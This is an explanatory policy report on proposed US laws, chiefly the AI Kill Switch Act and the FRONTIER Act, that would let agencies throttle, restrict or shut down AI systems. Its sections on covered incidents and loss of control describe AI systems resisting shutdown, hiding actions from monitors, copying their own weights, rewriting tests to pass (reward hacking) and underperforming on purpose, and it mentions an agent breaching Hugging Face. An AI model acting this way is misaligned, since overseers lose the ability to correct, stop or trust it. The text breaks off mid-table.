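# Statutory powers to restrict or shut down AI systems, and whom they cover

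## Legal ways to stop an AI system, and where the law stands

A statutory shutdown power lets a government agency order a company to slow, limit, suspend or stop an AI system. The law that creates the power sets what the agency may demand, which companies it may address and what must happen first. Officials in the European Union and elsewhere already hold some of these powers, and the US government has a patchy set of them. Congress has not passed a law that gives an agency such a power specifically over the most advanced AI. Two House bills, both dating from 23 July 2026, would do so. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Secretary of Commerce.

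### Some terms

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called model weights. During training, a computer adjusts these weights little by little until the outputs become useful. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications, usually abbreviated FLOP) or in dollars, and lawmakers use both measures to decide which models are large enough to regulate. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Chatbots and AI agents are both systems built around a model. An agent carries out tasks with little or no supervision.

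Inference happens on particular computers, and a company can halt it by cutting off the users or the machines. But the weights are a file that remains after the halt, and anyone with a copy can run the model again elsewhere. "Kill switch" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the bills propose. According to the German broadcaster DW, the lawmakers mean that a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes, not flip a physical switch.

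In the United States, a bill is a proposal that becomes law if the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A new bill normally goes to a committee, which may hold a hearing to take testimony and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, but many bills get neither. Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapse, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce them.

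An agency is a part of the executive branch, such as the Department of Commerce, and it can bind a company only where a law allows it to. It can issue a rule, which applies to a whole class of companies from then on, or an order, which applies to one company in one situation. An emergency order takes effect before any court has ruled on it, so the company has to comply before it can contest the order.

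### Five legal forms

A legislature can ban a type of AI system outright, without requiring an official to find that a particular system is dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to do this in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually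 means forced dissolution.

Published descriptions of this ban disagree about which systems it would cover. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a forbidden system as one that exceeds human performance across most domains, a higher bar than matching it across a broad range. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. One could argue that systems already in use meet the looser definitions, but that argument is much harder to make under the strictest one.

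Approval or testing before release is a milder form. A company may build the model, but it has to deal with the government before anyone outside can use it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed this in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, set out how it would work:

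- The Department of Energy would test models above a threshold of training compute, using attacks at least as strong as the ones it expects from people trying to get round a model's safeguards.
- Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.
- A developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and an open-source release would count as deployment.

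On this account, S. 2938 would require developers to take part in testing but would set no standard for their models to meet, so a model with a bad result could still go on sale. Within 360 days, the department would use the results to recommend a permanent regime to Congress, possibly including licensing. It would also have to develop options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence looked likely.

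A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closer to requiring government approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could get another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without them if the government missed its deadline.

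Testing in advance can miss some dangers because they only show up in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford, whom Biometric Update quoted on S. 2938, called such testing important but not enough, and also wanted harmful events to be reported after release. The remaining three forms can all apply to a system that is already running.

One legal way to stop an AI system is a court injunction, a judge's order to do something or to stop doing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) provides a route to one. If the Secretary of Homeland Security believes that somebody has violated the act, or is about to, the Secretary may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court for "appropriate relief", which ordinarily includes an injunction. If a company refused to build the shutdown controls that the act requires, for example, a judge could order it to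 build them. The advantage for the company is that someone independent of the agency decides, usually after hearing both sides. For the government, one drawback is that going to court takes time, though judges can grant short temporary orders very fast. Another is that the government has to show a breach of law, and an AI system can go badly wrong without its operator having breached anything.

Under the same bill, the Secretary would have to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment requiring covered companies to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off all or selected users, and shut the system down entirely. This duty would apply at all times, whether or not anything had gone wrong. It would not require companies to stop anything, but it is meant to ensure that they can, because an order to stop is of little use if the company has no reliable way to comply.

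Both House bills would also let an agency order a stop itself. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred yet. Neither bill requires a judge to approve the order first, so this is the fastest of the forms that involve a decision about a particular system, and the one in which an official's mistake does damage soonest. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to have been written with this risk in mind, since it requires the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical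 infrastructure when writing the shutdown rule.

One statute can combine several of these forms. The AI Kill Switch Act has a duty to maintain shutdown controls, a route to court and an agency order. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act includes audits, incident reports and an emergency order, but no separate duty to maintain shutdown controls. The bills also differ in how permanent a stop is meant to be. A company under an AI Kill Switch Act order must preserve the model weights, which keeps the evidence and makes it possible to return the model to service. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would ensure that a superintelligent system no longer existed.

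### How the two House bills got here

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. A discussion draft is a text released for comment, with no bill number or legal standing. Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft was 269 pages long and would freeze state AI laws for three years. It also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

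The bill followed seven weeks later. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced its introduction on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which described it as a product of the Great American AI Act framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the same date and shows the bill going immediately to two committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science, Space, and Technology. Some later accounts, including Crowell & Moring's, date the FRONTIER Act to June, but that was the month of the earlier draft.

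Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill's power to issue orders is for an AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach probably explains much of the attention the bill received, but not why it was written, since the text Lieu published carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

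Pressure on Congress grew in September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson responded that Congress could not rush AI legislation, while President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track the pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The House then left for the midterm campaign.

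The White House instead produced an accord, which Trump signed in September with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), described it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. A signatory that ignored it would break no law. Trump's executive order of 2 June is similar in this respect. It sets up a way for developers to show the government their models before release, but MeriTalk pointed out that it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

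### The position in December 2026

Both House bills are still in committee. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes him telling Bloomberg Government on 9 November that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. The 26 November article leaves open whether there will be a floor vote before the deadline, and mentions no hearing, markup or Senate companion (a matching bill in the other chamber) for H.R. 9917. Passage this year looks unlikely because so little time is left and Republicans still control the House.

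Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, but this may help the AI Kill Switch Act less than it seems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will be fourth in the House Democratic leadership, and Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Crowell & Moring count the Act among the measures to expect in the new Congress, where Lieu would have to introduce it again. But Trump could still veto it, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would need Republican votes for that, and they would normally need a few in the Senate just to reach the 60 votes that end debate.

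The FRONTIER Act may be revised. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that no bill text had followed, so the revised wording of the emergency power is not yet known. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final law and had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

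The other proposals are no further along. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that S. 2938 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described Sanders and Casar's proposed ban as unlikely to pass in the current Congress, even though employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it.

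The main American proposals and commitments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who may order | Against whom | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Companies that offer very large AI systems commercially | No; House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Developers of frontier models | No; House committees |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress bans directly; a new federal department enforces | Any person or entity | No; bill |
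| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Congress makes testing a condition of release; the Department of Energy tests | Developers of models above a compute threshold | No; Senate committee |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency reviews before release, under Commerce Department rules | Developers of covered foundation models | No; House committees |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; developers volunteer access | Nobody | Yes, but sharing is voluntary |
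| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody; six company heads signed | Signed, but voluntary |

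## What an agency may order: throttling, capability restriction, suspension and shutdown

An order to "stop" an AI system could mean several things, because a large commercial model is a service with many parts. A user's request first reaches software that checks the account and its limits. Filters may then screen the request for forbidden content. It then waits for one of the many machines that hold a copy of the model, and that machine computes the answer. If the model is working as an agent, other software carries out its actions, such as running code or opening web pages, and returns the results to the model for the next step. A company can intervene at any of these points and leave the rest of the service running.

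### What a company would do

**Throttling** reduces a system's inference rate, user access or computing power while it keeps running. A company could process fewer requests per minute, turn away new customers, put existing ones on a waiting list, or take machines out of the pool that serves the model. These measures mainly give people more time to respond. An agent that acts once a minute is much easier to follow than one that acts every second, but throttling helps little if a single action can do the damage.

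**Capability restriction** switches off or limits one thing a system can do while the rest stays available. Code execution and web browsing rely on software outside the model, so a company can disconnect them. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is harder to suppress because it is stored in the model's weights. The company would have to train the model further, which takes time, or block questions and answers on the subject with filters, which determined users sometimes get round.

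**Suspension** temporarily stops a system, or some users' access to it, with service expected to resume once conditions are met. A company can easily block one account by revoking a login or an access key, but blocking a pattern of use is harder because the company has to describe the pattern precisely enough for software to recognise it. Scanning thousands of computers for weaknesses, for example, might be the start of an attack or a security firm's work for its clients, and a crude block would stop both.

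A company can also stop all inference. Every request then returns an error, and an agent halfway through a task stops, possibly after sending a payment but before recording it. This goes further than ending user access because the company's own staff and internal agents also lose access to the model.

**Shutdown** ends all operation of a system, with no date set for its return. Besides stopping inference, the company would presumably cancel further training, take standby copies offline and disable any process that restarts the model automatically. The AI Kill Switch Act does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what a shutdown order would require beyond stopping inference.

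Customers may not lose the service entirely, since the company can move them to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The earlier version will only work as a substitute if the company has kept it ready to run and it doesn't have the same fault, which it may well have if both versions were trained similarly.

### The two lists in the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House bill divides these measures into two lists. The Secretary of Homeland Security must issue a rule requiring every covered company to keep the abilities listed in subsection (b)(1)(A). When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider the measures listed in subsection (b)(2)(A), but may leave them out.

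| Measure | Ability the rule must require, (b)(1)(A) | Measure to consider for the rule, (b)(2)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Yes | Not listed |
| Terminate user access | Yes | Not listed |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Yes | Not listed |
| Throttle inference, user access or computing power | Not listed | Yes |
| Disable or restrict a capability | Not listed | Yes |
| Suspend the whole system | Not listed | Yes |
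| Move dependent operations to a backup or earlier version | Not listed | Yes |
| Shut down | Yes | Yes |

The required abilities don't include suspending the whole system, but this makes little practical difference because a company that can stop inference can start it again later. The absence of throttling and capability restriction matters more. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle as a requirement in its announcement, and Anadolu Agency lists both throttling and disabling individual capabilities as requirements in an explainer. Under the bill as written, both would be required only if the Secretary chose to include them in the rule.

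Subsection (b)(2)(A) calls its measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase probably comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which sets out a toolkit for developers that discover dangerous capabilities or behaviour after releasing a model. The toolkit is based on incident response in cybersecurity and other industries, where organisations plan in advance how to contain a breach. It leaves the choice of correction to the developer. The bill would also match the measure to the danger, but would let a government official choose the measure in an emergency.

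### Whether an emergency order can require throttling

Under the emergency power in subsection (c)(1), once a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate" to the incident's type and urgency. This "may include" anything on the (b)(1)(A) list, which includes stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or uses, and shutting down, but not throttling or capability restriction.

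On a narrow reading, the Secretary can order only the actions in (b)(1)(A). The drafters had already listed throttling and capability restriction in (b)(2)(A), but they cited (b)(1)(A) for emergency orders. A plausible reason is that the (b)(2)(A) framework is meant for a credible risk of an incident, when mild measures make sense, while an emergency order follows an incident that has already happened. The narrow reading is also arguably fairer, because a company that defies an emergency order faces heavy daily fines and should be able to tell from the statute what an official can demand. It would also be odd to punish a company for failing to use a control that nobody had required it to build.

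On a broad reading, the Secretary can order any proportionate action, and (b)(1)(A) only gives examples. This fits the ordinary meaning of "may include". In *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941), the Supreme Court read "including" in a statute as introducing an example of a general principle, not a complete list. The cross-reference still has a purpose on this reading, because it confirms that even the harshest measures are available. Lieu's office also said the government's tools run "from initial slow down to a full shutdown", although judges give a sponsor's press release much less weight than the text.

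I think the word "proportionate" is the best argument for the broad reading. If a model hid one of its actions from a monitoring system and no one was hurt, that would still count as a covered incident. Suspending individual accounts would not help, because the fault is in the model. On the narrow reading, the Secretary would then have to choose between cutting off everybody and doing nothing, and it is hard to see why Congress would ask for a proportionate response but withhold the measures that make one possible.

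A court would probably accept the broad reading, but the company would have a respectable argument against it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency's view. Even if the Secretary lost, the Secretary could order the company to stop inference, then lift the order once the company agreed to run the system more slowly. It would be simpler for Congress to add a reference to (b)(2)(A).

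The broad reading leaves the limits of the power unclear. An order to halt the training of a successor model might be proportionate to a very serious incident, but all four actions in (b)(1)(A) concern a system that already exists. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it. Read that way, the power would cover slowing the system down but probably not stopping research on its successor.

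### Orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the bill text that Trahan's office published, an emergency order could cover all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. The section does not list permitted measures, and the Secretary of Commerce could limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, so throttling and capability restriction would both be possible. Commerce could, for example, let a model keep answering questions but forbid the company to connect it to tools that run code. It could also let the company run the model only while a certain filter or security measure was in place.

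The inclusion of development and internal use is a large difference from the AI Kill Switch Act, which is built around technology that a company offers to others. A company can use a model for months before selling it, for instance to write software or help train the next model, and some dangers could appear in that period. Commerce could stop a training run or bar the company's own researchers from using an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach at Hugging Face involved a model OpenAI had not released, which is one reason to doubt that the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered it.

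A company might try to escape an order by altering the model slightly and giving it a new name. The FRONTIER Act deals with this directly. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover:

- any model made by changing the weights of the named one, whether by further training, by compressing it or by merging it with another model;
- any model that someone trains after the order arrives, in substantial part, on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

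An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. This could include a cloud company that kept running the model at the developer's request. An order would not automatically cover earlier versions, since the developer did not make them by modifying the named model, so reverting to one would usually remain lawful. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent provisions. If a company under an order released a lightly retrained copy, the Secretary would have to either argue that the copy was still the same technology or issue another order.

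The FRONTIER Act has a different gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, presumably because thieves could steal the weights, but an emergency order can address only development, deployment and internal use. Commerce could make any of those activities conditional on better security, but it is not obvious what it could order a company to do if the company had stopped using a dangerous model and left the weights on a badly protected server.

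### Preserving the weights and checking compliance

A company that receives an order under the AI Kill Switch Act must preserve the model weights and the telemetry, meaning the records of how the system ran. Investigators need the weights to run the model again under controlled conditions and see whether it repeats the behaviour. They need the telemetry because the weights do not show what instructions the system received, which tools it used or what it did with them. Keeping the weights also lets the company restore the model if the order was a mistake, without a new training run that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

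*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a self-described early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before a favoured explanation becomes the official account. The bill's duty to preserve evidence begins only with the order, which may come days after the incident. In the meantime, the company could overwrite its logs as part of routine housekeeping. Starting the duty when the company learns of the incident would close this gap with little added burden.

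If the weights are kept, somebody could still steal the model or secretly run it, so compliance checks are important. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. The bill also lets the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony.

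Some measures would be much easier to check than others. Anyone with an account can find out whether a public chatbot still answers. To find out whether the company still uses the model internally, an inspector would need access to the company's machines or reliable records from them. Checking a throttling order would require figures on traffic and computing power from before and after the order. Capability restriction is probably the hardest to check, because a few failed attempts to make the model do something do not prove that nobody can.

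Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require a company to preserve weights, notify users or submit to an inspection after an order. Each order must set a timeline for compliance, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the largest developers must retain a licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records at any time, and the bill allows Commerce to require an extra assessment after a serious incident. For information about smaller frontier developers, which would have no such assessor, Commerce might have to rely on what they reported or on what came out in court.

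### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent users

Stopping a system can cause harm if people rely on it. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters could go back to typing them, but one that uses a model to decide which scans a doctor should read first would immediately need another way to sort them. An electricity company whose agent helps balance supply and demand might need trained staff ready to take over.

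Neither emergency power has an exception for such users. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with them mostly in the rulemaking, where the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. For an order itself, the bill requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." An official could reasonably consider the danger to patients, but this wording does not clearly require it, because it concerns the harm from the system rather than the harm from stopping it.

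The company must also, as far as practicable, tell each operator or user about the order and how it might affect them. There is no minimum notice period, so a warning could arrive after the service has stopped. It might not reach the hospital at all, because hospitals often buy software from a supplier that rents the model from its developer, and the developer may know only the supplier.

The FRONTIER Act would make it easier to spare these users, since an order can distinguish between categories of people and between purposes. Commerce could suspend a model but let hospitals keep using it for a few weeks. But section 8 does not direct the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure, so such an exemption would depend on someone at Commerce thinking of it under pressure.

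Users would have to provide much of the protection themselves by preparing for a shutdown. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget in *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already ask AI suppliers for a contractual right to stop a system. She advised them to work out when and how far they would use it, so that they do not disable technology they have come to depend on. The same planning would help if the government stopped the system. For example, a hospital that had practised working for a day without the model would be much better prepared than one that had only been promised notice.

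### What an order to a company cannot reach

An order can stop only what the company receiving it controls. The most important limit is that a developer can take down its own copy of a model's weights but cannot switch off copies that other people have already downloaded. EU law allows regulators to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot bring back files from people who want to keep them.

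O'Brien and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposals. The proposals are meant for models that users reach through an interface, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe the restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-source models such as Llama 2. Lieu also seems to be thinking mainly of closed models. In an August interview, which his office posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he cited unauthorized hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" to justify the bill's urgency.

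Shutting down a company's machines would also fail to stop a copy of its model running elsewhere, whether someone stole the weights or the model copied itself to an outside computer. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, which would allow the Secretary to issue an order. That is sensible if the system has not yet sent the weights anywhere.

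An order also cannot undo what a system has already done. If an agent has planted malicious software on somebody else's network, that software may keep running after the agent stops, and any passwords the agent stole remain compromised. Stopping the model prevents it from doing more harm, but the victims still have to find and repair the damage.

An American order may have little force against a foreign developer with no staff, servers or sales in the United States. Blocking U.S. access to its service would require different powers and would not stop the system from running abroad.

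### California's earlier attempt

The idea of a mandatory off switch predates both House bills. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have barred developers of the largest models from starting training until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". That meant they had to be able to stop training the model and stop running it and its derivatives, as far as they controlled them. The limit to what they controlled mattered to open-source developers, who had objected to an earlier draft because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

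SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown switch, but would not have empowered a state agency to order its use in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He put little emphasis on the shutdown duty. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, focused on transparency and left out the shutdown duty.

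### Whether a mandate would help

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar worry about the federal bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argued that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He also expected it to change how companies behave, because regulation can lead them to meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing to be safer. He called this a "false baseline of safety".

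Thierer is probably right about speed. An intrusion by an AI agent can unfold in hours, while the bill gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident and requires the Secretary to consult two other officials before issuing an order. By then the company will usually have either stopped the system itself or tried and failed, and if it has failed, an order may not help. The emergency power looks more useful against problems that develop more slowly, such as a profitable model that keeps misbehaving while its owner says the next update will fix it, because an order can make an unwilling company stop.

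The sponsors' arguments focus more on the duty to keep the controls. Lieu's office points out that no current law requires developers of powerful models to have a working way to intervene. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu describes the bill as targeted and says it would not dictate how companies build their models. He argues that if a system goes rogue or has unexpected capabilities, "you got to be able to turn it off". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the controls to brakes, which let cars go fast. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers that others cannot.

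This is a fair answer to part of the objection. The duty would take little from a company that can already shut down its models safely, and would make other companies improve. Bhargava's account of customers asking for stop controls before any law requires them also suggests that commercial pressure would continue once there was a legal minimum. But she expects opposition because the controls are costly and difficult to build, especially into existing systems, and that difficulty could make Thierer's false baseline a real problem. The bill requires companies to maintain the capability but doesn't expressly require them to test it. A company could install a switch, document it for the regulator and never find out whether it works with thousands of agents running. The duty would be much less useful without regular drills, which the Secretary could require in the rule.

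Other critics accept the switch but disagree about who should control it or how much it can do. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying that companies, not the government, should be in charge of it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would operate the controls but would have to use them when ordered, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and wanted continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring and a kill switch are complementary, because a company or an official has to notice that something is wrong before deciding to stop a system.

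## What must happen before an order may be issued

The AI Kill Switch Act's emergency power can be used only if a covered incident "has occurred", while the FRONTIER Act's requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The two conditions therefore overlap less than one might expect.

### Covered incidents

The AI Kill Switch Act defines a covered incident as any of four things happening "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

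- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
- conduct of the technology that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its faults.

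A person, as well as the AI system, can interfere with a shutdown. If an engineer secretly kept a model running after her managers told her to turn it off, that would seem to count as interference, even if the model behaved perfectly. A shutdown command that failed because of an ordinary software bug probably wouldn't count, since "sabotage" and "interference" suggest that someone or something obstructed the shutdown.

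The harm test leaves open whether deliberate misuse counts. Suppose a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's network and ten patients die. The bill covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", which could mean unintended by either or by both. The developer did not intend the deaths, but the bill does not define "operator", so the criminal might count as one. Covering conduct that either did not intend seems the better reading, because stopping the model would be just as useful after a crime as after an accident. Injuries count only through the economic damages they cause, and the bill does not define "economic damages" either. If these include lost sales and repairs, a long outage at a large retailer could reach $100 million, but the Secretary would have to estimate the total in days, which often takes insurers months.

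Concealment does not have to be serious to count, but it may be hard to prove. People can compare what a model did with what it reported, but they can only infer what it intended. The testing exclusion also rules out some of the best evidence, because a company is most likely to catch a model hiding a capability during a test, for example by finding that it answers questions about weapons badly on purpose.

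A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context;
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorized access to its own model weights.

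These are only examples, and the general words before them are very broad. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software, and the agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes, a goal nobody intended. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as present in current frontier models. Under a literal reading of the bill, a popular coding agent would produce covered incidents all the time, and its developer would have 15 days to report each one it knew about.

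A court might confine the definition to events about as serious as the examples. But some events that fit the examples are trivial. An agent that raised its own spending limit from $50 to $60 would have altered an operational rule without authorization. If the definition is read literally, the Secretary could nearly always point to some incident, and the only real limit would be that the order must be proportionate. Congress could fix this by requiring that the system's conduct caused or risked serious harm.

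The bill also sets no limit on how old an incident may be, so the Secretary could base an order on a fault that the company had repaired months earlier. However, a severe order would be hard to defend as proportionate to the "immediacy" of such an incident.

### Imminent catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

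- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. Property includes intangible property, such as trade secrets, but not the value of shares.

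The bill sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material". If experts thought a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths next year, or ten expected deaths, some officials would call the risk material and others would not. Elsewhere, the bill has outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The emergency power doesn't require this comparison, so a very useful model could meet the condition as easily as a useless one. The Secretary could still consider the benefits, since the bill permits an order but never requires one.

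The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may also be weaker than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, rather than the disaster, to be present or impending. A risk that a model will help somebody build a weapon in three years is arguably present today, and on that reading almost every catastrophic risk would be imminent.

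A court would probably resist this. Judges sometimes use the ordinary meaning of a defined term to narrow its definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as the use of "chemical weapons", although the statutory definition literally covered it. The word "imminent" could narrow the definition here in a similar way. The bill would still be better if it said how soon the disaster must be expected.

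The Secretary of Commerce must set out the facts and main reasons for a finding in writing. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them in a technical assessment. But the Secretary can issue a provisional order before either step, on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Some of the evidence would come from the assessors whom the largest developers must retain. An assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent source of early warning, and requires the Secretary to explain the determination only in a report to Congress after the order.

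### Acting after an event and acting on a danger

The difference is easiest to see in examples, assuming that each bill covers the company and the model.

| Situation | Covered incident? | Imminent catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent doing office work hides an action from a monitoring system, and nobody is hurt | Yes | Probably not |
| A model unexpectedly recommends wrong drug doses, and 12 patients die in different hospitals | Yes | No: too few deaths, no single incident, and not a listed kind |
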